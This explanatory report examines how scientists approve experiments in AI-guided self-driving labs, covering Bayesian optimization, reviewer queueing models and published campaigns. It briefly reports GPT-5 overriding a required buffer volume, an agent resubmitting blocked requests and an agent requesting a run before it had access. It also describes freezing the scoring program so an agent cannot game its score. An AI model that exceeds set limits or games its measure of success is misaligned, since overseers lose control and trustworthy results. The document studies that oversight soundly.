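# Approving single experiments, batches or whole campaigns in AI-guided laboratories

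## What scientists approve in an AI-guided laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments, automated instruments run them, and the results inform the next choice. Chemists and materials scientists build them to search for better reaction conditions, catalysts, thin films and mixtures, usually where there are far more possible recipes than anyone could test. Robots alone do not make a laboratory self-driving. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of a sample changer that works a hundred times a second but has no autonomy because it follows a fixed script. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction and traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that screened compounds and used the results to pick the next ones to test.

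Someone still has to approve experiments before they run. One approval may cover a single experiment, a batch or a whole campaign. Its scope affects how long the instruments stand idle and how often a person can object.

### The loop

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the laboratory's cycle into four steps. Software translates an objective into operations, instruments and robots carry them out, the system collects the measurements, and those measurements inform the next decision. A campaign is a series of experiments run toward one stated objective under one budget.

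*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes a campaign to grow carbon nanotubes faster. The campaign varied four settings: ethylene pressure, hydrogen pressure, the amount of water vapour, and temperature. After each growth run, the system extracted the growth rate from laser measurements inside the reactor, and a program picked the four values for the next run. It found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments. Testing every combination of ten values per setting would have taken 10,000 experiments.

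A person fits most naturally into this cycle after an experiment is proposed and before it is run. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) observes that moving from analysing one result to designing the next experiment today requires a human in every iteration. Their system hands that step to an AI agent.

### How the algorithm picks the next experiment

In a textbook reaction from chemical engineering, substance A turns into the wanted product B, which in turn decays into the waste product C. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) uses this reaction as a test problem. The chemist can adjust the temperature and the residence time, which is how long the mixture stays in the reactor. If the reactor is too cool or the time too short, most of A never reacts. If the reactor is too hot or the time too long, B turns into C. The best yield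 lies in between, and a chemist who does not know the two reaction rates has to search for it.

Suppose the allowed range is 40 to 120 °C and 1 to 20 minutes. The campaign starts with a handful of experiments scattered over that range. A program then fits a statistical model, called a surrogate model, to the results. The model predicts the yield of every untried pair of settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar yields, so its predictions are more certain close to experiments already run and less certain in the gaps between them.

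The program next scores every candidate with an acquisition function. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with a shortfall counting as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)]

f(x) is the unknown true yield at settings x, and y_best is the best yield measured. If the model predicts a mean μ with standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is (μ − y_best)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − y_best)/σ and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution.

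Suppose the best yield so far is 62%. Near the conditions that gave it, at 85 °C and 9 minutes, the model predicts 64%, give or take 2 points. At 60 °C and 18 minutes, where nobody has run an experiment, it predicts 56%, give or take 12. The expected improvement is 2.2 percentage points for the first candidate and 2.4 for the second, so the program proposes the second, although its predicted yield is six points below the current best. A reviewer who saw only the 56% would have good reason to reject it, so reviewers need to see the uncertainty as well.

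After the experiment, the program refits the model and scores everything again. If the measured yield were 70%, the next proposals would move toward the cool, slow corner of the range; if it were 45%, they would probably return to around 85 °C. This repeated fitting and choosing is Bayesian optimization. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual stopping points: after a fixed number of experiments, at a yield above some threshold, or when the model's uncertainty is low enough.

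Each proposal thus depends on every result up to that moment. A person may approve an experiment in the morning and find by noon that new results would have changed the choice, leaving a stale approval.

People also make several decisions before the first proposal. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, name three: the settings that may vary, the constraints, and the objective. A poorly chosen objective can misdirect the whole campaign. In the A-to-B-to-C reaction, the share of A consumed is easy to measure, but it keeps rising while B decays into waste. Liu and colleagues found the same problem on a real instrument when they compared oxidants for making an organic dye. The hypochlorite mixtures consumed nearly all the starting material but gave less than a tenth of the product signal that potassium permanganate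 gave, so a campaign that ranked conditions by consumption would have picked the wrong ones.

### The same week under three approval units

An approval unit is the experiment, batch or campaign that one sign-off covers. It need not match the number of experiments the program chooses between model updates or the number the instrument runs at once. For example, scientists can sign off separately on each of the 96 reactions in a plate, or sign once for a whole campaign in which the program chooses experiments one at a time.

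The reaction above, run on one automated instrument with one reviewer, gives a case concrete enough to compare the units.

| Quantity | Value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Instruments | One |
| Length of one experiment, measurement included | 30 minutes |
| Reviewer present | Monday to Friday, 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Approval wait while the reviewer is present | 10 minutes on average, reading included |
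| Time to read one proposal | 5 minutes |
| Night gap | 14 hours |
| Weekend gap, Friday 18:00 to Monday 08:00 | 62 hours |

The approval wait is the time from a proposal's submission to the reviewer's decision.

**One experiment.** At 08:00 on Monday the program submits a single proposal, 60 °C and 18 minutes, which the reviewer sees beside all the results so far. The reviewer approves it at about 08:10, the experiment runs until 08:40, and the program refits its model and submits the next proposal. This cycle happens about fifteen times before 18:00. The proposal that follows the day's last result waits until the next morning, or until Monday if it is submitted on Friday. The reviewer reads every proposal before it runs, and each proposal is based on all earlier results.

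**One batch.** The program submits a list of experiments, for example ten, with all their settings. At five minutes each, the reviewer needs 50 minutes to read them, and can remove individual experiments or reject the whole batch. The rest go into the approved queue, which holds signed experiments waiting for the instrument, and keep it busy for up to five hours. The reviewer decides on all ten before seeing any results, so if the first three runs show that low temperatures don't work, the remaining low-temperature runs still go ahead unless somebody removes them. To keep the instrument working overnight, the reviewer has to sign 28 experiments before going home, and for the weekend 124.

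To approve a whole campaign, the reviewer reads and signs a page of limits on Monday morning, before the program has proposed any experiments. The limits might allow 40 to 120 °C, 1 to 20 minutes, named stock solutions and at most 200 experiments, with the yield of B as the measure of success and an early stop at 90%. The program then proposes, runs and learns from one experiment at a time, day and night. It does not need the reviewer again until it reaches the early stop or finishes its 200 experiments, at about noon on Friday.

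A reviewer approving a single experiment or a batch judges the actual experiments, but a reviewer approving a campaign judges the boundaries that experiments must stay within. Any experiment within them is then allowed, including 20 minutes at 120 °C, which an experienced chemist might cross off a list at a glance because so much of the B would be gone.

Scientists in real laboratories approve anything from single steps to whole campaigns. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, had an agent search for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent in small increments, each explicitly approved. Liu and colleagues had an expert approve the objective, the measure, the instrument method, the injection volume, the budget and the allowed samples once, after which the agent worked without further sign-off. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026),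 a researcher and an agent set the goal together, and the agent then repeats the loop on its own. One such campaign ran 151 experiments on live hardware in 20.8 hours. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys a similar range in coding agents. Claude Code by default asks about each command, Devin asks about a plan, and Copilot CLI can replace many questions with one session-wide permission.

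### Approving, watching and hard limits

Scientists approve an experiment before it runs, and watch and intervene while it is under way. When approval is required, the instrument stays idle until someone gives it, whereas under supervision with a veto the experiment goes ahead unless someone objects. Laboratories often combine the two. Le Houx's scale of autonomy, meant for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources, includes a level at which the system manages the campaign and the human operator can veto significant deviations. The levels in *Safe-SDL* (2026) range from direct human control of every safety-critical decision to monitoring and handling exceptions.

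The right to intervene offers little protection when nobody is monitoring the campaign. Liu and colleagues gave their researcher an emergency stop that overrode everything else. The researcher's longest period without sending a message lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Any protection during those hours came mostly from the campaign's software.

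That protection consists of hard limits, rules that a program enforces the same way every time, at any hour and without making anyone wait. In the Toronto system, software checks each request against the emergency stop, the campaign limits and a list of approved instrument methods before anything reaches the instrument. After approving a campaign, the researcher has to switch on the agent's access separately before it can start. When the agent requested a run before that, the software rejected it. Zhang and colleagues want the devices' own interlocks to act regardless of how confident the model is.

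The limits on an approved campaign can sometimes be changed without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving a campaign, the researcher in Liu and colleagues' study asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval procedure.

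Limits also cover only the problems their designers anticipated. In Möller and colleagues' campaign, the goal was a droplet that met a surface at a particular angle. A backlight had shifted slightly, so the image software could not find the droplet's outline in two runs, and the campaign program recorded both failures as 180°, a very bad score. A range check would not have flagged either mixture, because both were within the feasible range. They were also close to the best results at that stage, so the false scores pushed the search away from a promising region. The agent noticed the faulty scoring when it reviewed the results, and an experimentalist traced the missing measurements to the backlight.

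Many designs reserve human judgment for cases that rules do not settle. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then approves low-risk actions automatically, and sends the rest to a person. Le Cong, a gene-editing researcher, suggests in *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* that the instructions for a laboratory agent should require human approval for any action the protocol does not mention.

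### What a larger unit buys and gives up

Approving work in larger units means fewer waits and fewer chances for a person to say no. In the running example, the reviewer has about 75 such chances a week when approving single experiments and perhaps two when approving campaigns.

In a flow-chemistry campaign that Möller and colleagues ran over five days and eight hours, the equipment worked for 34 hours and stood idle for 94. Limited human working hours caused only some of the idle time. One stop to prepare hardware took 45 hours, and no change in sign-off would have shortened it.

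The value of the lost chances to review is harder to measure, because it depends on how the reviewer would use them. A reviewer who gets too many requests starts to rubber-stamp them, approving without examination. Software designers call this approval fatigue. Seventy-five such approvals may protect a laboratory less than one careful reading of a campaign plan.

Careful attention catches errors, but it takes time. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign by Andrew Cooper and colleagues in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each. A language model needed about one hour, and its experiments were completed at twice the rate. But the model kept to a narrow set of formulations and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. With the same budget of 160 experiments, the chemists tried a wider variety and found a catalyst that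 was on average more active than those from the model's two runs. The chemists spent those 13 minutes devising experiments, which is more work than checking somebody else's, so we can't infer what a five-minute review would have caught.

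## Where people signed off in published campaigns

Scientists who publish a campaign often describe the robots and search algorithm at length and the human approvals in a sentence or two, but their papers usually show what people decided before, during and after the run. Dividing the number of experiments by the number of those decisions shows roughly how many experiments each decision covered. An experiment here means one distinct recipe or set of conditions, so four copies of the same recipe count once.

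### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo protein campaign

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells. Researchers break the cells open, collect the machinery, and add DNA, salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. These ingredients affect one another, so the cheapest good mixture is hard to find by intuition. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a six-month search for the mixture that would make a standard fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, designed the mixtures. A cloud laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, tested them. Customers operate a cloud laboratory remotely through software.

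People made the broadest decisions before the first plate was run. In an interview for *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that Ginkgo and OpenAI picked the problem together. People then set the objective and the experimental guardrails, and left the details of each design to GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff also wrote every protocol that the instruments followed, so GPT-5 could only fill in recipes. Each 384-well plate held 78 recipes in four copies, with protein standards and controls in the remaining wells.

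GPT-5 submitted each plate as a structured file, and a program compared the file with a schema, a formal description of a valid plate. The program checked the plate's layout and controls, the number of copies of each recipe, and whether each ingredient was in stock and within its allowed volume. Some designs failed, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed.

To choose among the valid designs, the team had a second language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, critique and score them in the first three rounds. They used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the last round they graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written. Good recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues therefore detected no benefit from the model reviewer, but they changed so much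 else between rounds that they could have missed a modest one. Their main text does not describe a person approving any plate before it ran.

People did intervene between rounds, and sometimes during them.

| Round | Plates | Distinct recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Stock solutions, during the round |
| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change to the set-up |
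| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Added reagents that GPT-5 had suggested, some of them only in Step 3 |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template and cell extract; internet, computer and more data for GPT-5; no scoring |
| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to Step 3 |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring by the experts' rubric |

The change in stock solutions began when GPT-5 noted early in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40% within a plate. Ginkgo's scientists diluted some stocks so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and replaced or adjusted others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17%.

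GPT-5 could also request reagents that were not on the menu, but only people could add them. It made so many requests in its notebook that the team had it rank them, then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the menu. Most of the enzymes it requested were not for sale.

Step 3 brought the largest set of changes. People gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and the preprint describing the record to beat. They also returned more data to it, including liquid-handling errors and the actual incubation times, which the plate design alone did not show. Plates normally incubated for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others got six hours with shaking, depending on which instruments were free.

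Cost and yield improved sharply in Step 3, but the better DNA and cell extract arrived at the same time as the new tools, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 and how much from the team. Buntz reports that Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the previous record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to its own. There is some evidence that GPT-5 did contribute. Before it had the preprint, it had already suggested replacing an expensive class of building blocks with a cheaper one, the same substitution that was central to Jewett's result.

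People also had the final say on the result. After Step 3, the team grouped the best recipes by similarity, picked a varied selection, and retested them in larger formats, including 2-millilitre tubes that staff prepared by hand. The headline cost of $422 per gram, compared with the earlier record of $698, comes from those tubes. The same recipe yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the robot's 384-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture.

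#### 480 plates or 580

Published figures for the campaign's size differ. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 distinct recipes in their results, but over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger figures for the same six rounds, while Buntz gives 480 plates and 36,000 experiments.

None of them explains the gap. The larger count includes about 100 more plates and 6,500 more recipes, or roughly 65 recipes per plate, close to the average of 62 on the other 480. The additional plates were therefore probably ordinary screening plates, since small follow-up tests would have repeated old recipes. The team may have left them out of the round-by-round tally because their data never went back to GPT-5, though that is a guess.

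The count of 480 plates is better for comparing human decisions, because the plates in the six rounds add up to exactly that number. The recipes in those rounds add up to 28,008, which is 1,519 (about 5%) short of the stated total of 29,527. Recipes that recurred in several rounds can't explain the difference, since they would make the total smaller than the sum. The difference does not affect the comparison, which uses 480 plates and 29,527 recipes.

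#### How much each decision covered

If the original plan counts as the only approval, it covered all 29,527 recipes. But people could revise the plan before each round, and did so several times. If each round counts as a new decision, each decision covered about 4,900 recipes on average, with a range from 1,656 in Step 1 to 7,809 in Step 5.

One reviewer could not have approved these recipes one by one during the campaign, which took half a year. At five minutes per recipe, the reading time in the running example, the work would have taken about 2,460 hours, or 49 weeks at 50 hours a week. One person could have managed approval by plate, which would have taken 40 hours in total at five minutes per plate.

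The team found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates, both after the plates had run. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up holding more than the specified 20 microlitres. The team then tightened the schema. In the other, a unit-conversion error in GPT-5's code left only glucose and ribose in each well, and the reactions made no protein. A biologist who opened that file would probably have noticed the missing ingredients. But two bad plates is a small loss, so those 40 hours of review would have achieved little unless the reviewer also caught weak designs that looked valid, and the two failures don't show how many of those there were.

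### History: campaigns from 2020 to 2024

Scientists let machines run whole campaigns before language models were used in laboratories. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used a free-roaming robot in a Liverpool laboratory to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to release hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten ingredients and settings, and found mixtures six times as active as the starting ones. People decided what could go into the mixtures, then a Bayesian search chose the experiments in batches and the robot carried them out autonomously. No one had to approve the batches, which were only for scheduling, so one human decision covered all 688 experiments.

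Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, tested delegation on a much smaller scale. Their system, Coscientist, used the language model GPT-4 to plan chemistry and write code for a liquid-handling robot. Given one plain-language request to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, it searched the web for procedures, chose among the reagents on hand and wrote the protocol. When it used the wrong command for a heating module, it looked up the documentation and corrected the code itself. People carried the plates between instruments but made no decisions during the run.

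Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues at Liverpool (2024) automated exploratory synthesis in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*. A search for the best yield has one number to maximize, but exploratory reactions can give several products, some of them unexpected, and chemists usually look at the data to decide which to pursue. For each type of chemistry, experts made that judgment in advance by setting pass or fail criteria for mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance results. A reaction had to pass both before the system would take it further, and the system repeated promising reactions to check that they were reproducible. Mobile robots moved the samples between instruments that human chemists also used.

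The chemists in that campaign approved a rule that then determined the next step in each case. They therefore could not rescue an interesting reaction that failed a criterion, which may be a larger loss in exploratory work than in optimization.

### Other campaigns of 2026

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, people kept a check on the experiments themselves. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, built a system to study baker's yeast. It looks for logical patterns in a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast and links those patterns to measurements of substances inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, such as that yeast with more of a certain amino acid will better tolerate a certain poison. The system ranked the hypotheses, language-model agents designed experiments to test the top ones, and automated equipment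 grew and analysed the yeast.

At Chalmers, people prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates, and carried scripts and data between machines that had no network connection. They also reviewed the proposed experiments for safety but left the scientific choice to the system. Chalmers is one of the few cases in which a person looked at proposals before they ran.

The team tested nine hypotheses. One needed no new experiment because the data already existed, so at most eight new experiments came up for review. If each had its own review, the ratio was one experiment per sign-off. The yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction for three of the nine. Only one hypothesis grew out of an earlier result in the same study, which is much less feedback than Burger's robot or GPT-5 had. A safety review is easy to fit in at that pace.

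The university announced the work on 30 September 2026 in an article titled *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). Wik quotes the senior author, Ross King, as saying that people remain essential for setting priorities and for ethical oversight. The article does not mention the safety review or the plate transfers, which readers would learn about only from the paper.

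*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system at the University of Toronto that builds new laboratory capabilities as well as using them. To make quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit different colours depending on their size, it developed the liquid handling, robot transfers and optical measurement the synthesis needed. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans, while software guardrails and sensors governed execution. The resulting experiment filled 96 wells, took 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C. Approval mattered more here than in a recipe search because the plan included movements the robots had only just learned. The system therefore simulated new operations first and needed approval for physical trials.

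*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* gives the clearest account of how its campaigns were approved. The researcher approves the goals, the measure of success and the plan. The software then freezes the goals and the program that calculates the measure, so the agent cannot improve its score by changing the calculation. The agent works until it reaches the goal, the researcher steps in, or an optional time limit expires. The campaign of 151 experiments therefore had one approval at the start, and a person could interrupt it.

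In some laboratories that their users call self-driving, people still choose the experiments. In *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, a materials scientist describes a search for organic laser materials on a platform from Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group in Toronto. The researchers designed 252 candidate molecules, used quantum-chemical calculations to select 51, and grouped them into batches. The robots synthesized, isolated and measured about 15 a day, often overnight. Two of the molecules emitted light beyond 700 nanometres, which is rare for such materials. No algorithm used one batch's results to choose the next batch's molecules, and people effectively approved every experiment by choosing it.

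### What "autonomous" covered

The campaigns used "autonomous" to describe different parts of the work. In the organic laser search it covered the bench work, and in Coscientist it covered planning a procedure that people had requested. Burger's robot and GPT-5 could also choose each new experiment based on the results so far, within limits that people had set. The Chalmers system had the most freedom to choose the scientific question, but people reviewed its experiments before they ran. A system may have much freedom at one step and very little at another, so the word "autonomous" alone does not show whether people approved single experiments, batches or the whole campaign.

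The number of experiments per sign-off is also an uneven measure, and a larger number does not always mean that people took a larger risk. One GPT-5 recipe used 20 microlitres of liquid, whereas one candidate in the laser search required scientists to synthesise and purify a new molecule. Where scientists did not describe a sign-off, the table lists the decision that allowed the experiments to begin and marks it as inferred.

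| Campaign | Approval unit | Experiments per sign-off | Basis | What ran without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möller and colleagues, ethanol and detergent | One increment | 1 | Stated | The agent's proposals |
| Brunnsåker and colleagues, yeast | One proposed experiment, for safety | About 1 | Review stated, ratio inferred | Hypotheses, experimental design, most bench work |
| Boiko and colleagues (history) | One request | 2 | Inferred | Planning and robot code |
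| *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* | One batch | About 15 | Stated | Synthesis and measurement |
| Liu and colleagues, dye oxidants | One campaign | 20 injections, later 30 | Stated | Choice of measurements and interpretation |
| Bai and colleagues, quantum dots | One plan | Up to 96 wells | Approval stated, ratio inferred | Robot skills and execution, within guardrails |
| *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* | One campaign | 151 | Stated | The whole loop, with a person able to interrupt |
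| Burger and colleagues, photocatalysts (history) | One campaign | 688 | Inferred | Choice and execution of experiments |
| Dai and colleagues, exploratory synthesis (history) | Pass or fail criteria for one type of chemistry | Every reaction under those criteria | Criteria stated | Selection and repetition of successful reactions |
| Smith and colleagues, protein synthesis | One campaign, with revisions between rounds | 29,527, or about 4,900 per round | Inferred | Recipe design, checking and most execution |

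## Approving experiments one at a time

Among the campaigns above, people judged individual proposals only in the ethanol-and-detergent search and, for safety, in the Chalmers yeast study. How much this review slows an instrument depends mainly on how long each experiment takes.

Software first checks that the instrument can run the proposed experiment, and the reviewer then decides whether to approve it. The program submits its next proposal only after the result is in. With one instrument, no new result can arrive between the approval and the run, so no approval is based on outdated results.

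### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer with five minutes needs the case for an experiment on one page. The page for the proposal at 60 °C and 18 minutes might look like this (the past experiments and the volume are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact conditions | 60 °C, 18 minutes, named stock solution, usual yield measurement |
| Predicted result | 56% yield, give or take 12 points |
| Reason for the choice | Expected improvement of 2.4 points; the runner-up, 85 °C and 9 minutes, scores 2.2 |
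| Nearest past experiments | 70 °C, 14 minutes: 58%; 50 °C, 12 minutes: 43% |
| Cost | 30 minutes of instrument time, 5 millilitres of stock solution |
| Hazards | Usual precautions for the solvent; temperature below its boiling point |

The reviewer should see the conditions the instrument will receive. King lists translating a chosen experiment into an executable protocol as a separate step in the laboratory cycle, and warns that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard. The unit-conversion error that spoiled a plate in the Ginkgo campaign was in GPT-5's code, so a reviewer who read only the intended recipe could have missed it.

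Seeing the most similar past experiments lets the reviewer check the data behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself. The two false scores in the ethanol-and-detergent search would have looked odd beside good results from similar mixtures. Comparing each new result with the model's prediction can also expose bad data. If the model predicted 56% with a standard deviation of 12 points and the run gave 20%, the result is three standard deviations too low, and someone should check the instrument before approving another experiment.

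The reason for a choice is harder to present, because the program may have folded several considerations into one number. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice of the next experiment as a search for the highest value of

expected usefulness + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ are weights that somebody has to set. An experiment can win on this score despite a high risk if the program expects to learn enough from it. A reviewer who sees only the total can't tell, so the page should give the four parts separately. For cheap experiments the useful figure may be a ratio: *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model learns per unit of resource spent.

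The software checks that Liu and colleagues built control which requests reach the instrument, but they do not assess whether an experiment is dangerous, so information about hazards has to come from a separate source. The team suggests adding a chemical-safety agent. Their single-measurement form also contains less than the page above. It holds the sample, the project and the measurement job. The agent can fill in the form for a person to submit, and its reasoning appears in the chat beside the form.

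### What the reviewer can decide

The reviewer can approve the proposal, reject it, amend it or ask a question.

Rejecting an experiment adds no result, so a program that simply refits its model will get the same model and propose the same experiment again. If the software blocks only that exact point, the next proposal may be 60 °C and 17.9 minutes. The reviewer should therefore state a region and a reason, such as "nothing above 15 minutes below 65 °C, because the product settles out", and the program should treat the region as a constraint. Language-model agents can also repeat requests. Liu and colleagues' software blocked three identical repeated requests during their campaign, using a check they included to prevent runaway resubmission.

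If the reviewer changes the conditions, the software should repeat its checks and show the prediction for the new settings before the reviewer signs. The model must then learn from the conditions actually used. Otherwise it will, for example, attach a yield measured at 65 °C to a recipe at 60 °C, and later predictions for similar conditions will be slightly wrong.

When a reviewer replies with a question, the instrument waits until someone answers. This delays a short experiment more than any other reply would, but the delay is trivial for a week-long synthesis.

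Zhang and colleagues want execution records to preserve the scientific context and the conditions under which the system allowed each physical action. When a reviewer approves experiments one at a time, that means storing the page as the reviewer saw it, the decision and the reason.

### What the wait costs

Let T be the length of an experiment and W the approval wait. If each proposal depends on the last result, the instrument runs for T, stands idle for W, and starts again. It is therefore busy for a fraction

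T / (T + W)

of the time. In the running example, T is 30 minutes and W is 10, so the instrument is busy 75% of the time while the reviewer is at work.

Over a full day, use of the instrument drops to 31%, or about 15 of a possible 48 experiments. Over a week, with the reviewer away at weekends, it drops to 22%, or 75 of 336. Of the 33 experiments lost each weekday, five are lost to the approval wait and 28 overnight. A phone alert that halved the wait to five minutes would raise daytime use to 86% but add only about two experiments a day.

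An algorithm that needs fewer experiments can make up for some of the lost time. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed studies that compared algorithm-guided campaigns with a reference strategy such as random sampling. The median acceleration factor was 6, meaning that the reference strategy needed six times as many experiments to reach the same performance. At that ratio, 75 algorithm-chosen experiments would match about 450 random ones, more than the 336 that an instrument could run in a week without stopping. But the factor tends to grow with the number of settings, and the example has only two, so this advantage could easily disappear. A program with approval for a whole campaign can also choose experiments just as carefully and keep running overnight.

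The program also takes time to choose. In simulated campaigns of 8 to 24 measurements, Liu and colleagues' agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning in total, or roughly a minute per measurement. They assumed that each measurement took 15 minutes, so if the agent's reasoning were the only delay, the instrument would be busy about 94% of the time. If a ten-minute human approval replaced that minute, the instrument would be busy 60% of the time.

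### One reviewer, several instruments

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each proposal can review at most 12 an hour. An instrument running half-hour experiments without a break needs two approvals an hour, so one reviewer could serve six such instruments.

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out, a measure Olsen and Wood introduced in *Fan-out* for one person operating several robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a version that divides the time a robot can go without attention by the time each interaction takes, then adds one. Here that gives 30/5 + 1 = 7. There is room for the extra instrument because each instrument is idle while its proposal is under review, and so sends in slightly fewer than two proposals an hour.

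Cummings and Mitchell argued that this is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. They tested operators who each supervised four simulated drones, and extended the interaction time to include the queue for the operator's attention and the delay before the operator noticed a problem. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice problems. If five of the ten minutes in the running example pass before the reviewer opens the proposal, their formula gives 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4 instruments. This limit is cautious for a laboratory because the reviewer can do other work during those five minutes.

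A queueing model shows what happens between four instruments and many. Operations researchers developed it for factories, where machines run, break down and wait for one repairman. In a laboratory, an instrument "breaks down" when it finishes an experiment and needs an approval. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a set of lecture notes, derives the solution. Suppose N instruments each run their own campaign, and each spends 35 minutes away from the reviewer per cycle (30 running and 5 before anyone opens the proposal), followed by an average of 5 minutes of reading. With r = 35/5 = 7, the probability that k instruments are away from the reviewer is

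p(k) = (rᵏ / k!) · p(0)

where p(0) makes the probabilities add up to one. The reviewer has nothing to read only when all N are away, so the reviewer is reading for a fraction 1 − p(N) of the time and approves 12 × (1 − p(N)) experiments an hour. The derivation assumes that reading times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Running times can have any distribution, so experiments of fixed length fit the model.

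A full cycle lasts N divided by the approvals per hour, and the approval wait is that time minus the 30 minutes of running. This is Little's law, which *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) applies in the same way to computers that share a processor.

| Instruments | Approval wait | Each instrument busy | Reviewer reading | Experiments per hour, all instruments |
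|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 75% | 13% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11 min | 72% | 36% | 4.3 |
| 6 | 15 min | 67% | 67% | 8.0 |
| 8 | 19 min | 62% | 82% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 24 min | 55% | 92% | 11.1 |
| 12 | 32 min | 49% | 97% | 11.7 |

With six instruments, the reviewer is still free for a third of the day, but the wait has already grown by half because of irregular timing. If experiments finished at evenly spaced times and every proposal took exactly five minutes to read, no instrument would queue. Doubling the number of instruments to twelve increases the laboratory's output by only 45%.

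A laboratory manager who watches only the list of waiting proposals will also underestimate the problem, because the loss is in the instruments' running hours. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people checking AI output that arrives at a steady average rate however long the backlog. In such a queue, if the reviewer were busy 92% of the time, each proposal would wait nearly an hour before the reviewer began reading it. In the laboratory model the wait is about 14 minutes, because an idle instrument sends no proposals and the backlog can never exceed the number of instruments.

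Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that threshold, the reviewer should take on at most six instruments, and fewer if they have other work. Bartolucci and Vivo add that it is rational for busy reviewers to check less, so the table's constant five minutes is probably too high for the busiest reviewers.

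Laboratories with several reviewers can gain by having them share one list of experiments awaiting approval. In an example from the lecture notes, a factory has 60 machines and 10 repairmen. If each repairman looks after six machines, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day, and if all ten serve all 60 machines, it makes 39.7. However, any repairman in the model can fix any machine, whereas an expert in polymers may not be able to judge a catalyst.

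### How long real experiments take

The table applies the same ten-minute wait to published speeds, with a reviewer present throughout.

| Work | Time per experiment | Instrument busy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, dye reaction | 16 hours | 99% |
| Liu and colleagues, one measurement of a finished reaction | 15 minutes (assumed) | 60% |
| Liverpool mobile robot | About 14 minutes on average | 59% |
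| Fast fluidic systems | About 2 minutes | 17% |
| Microfluidic reactor, one measurement | About 36 seconds | 6% |

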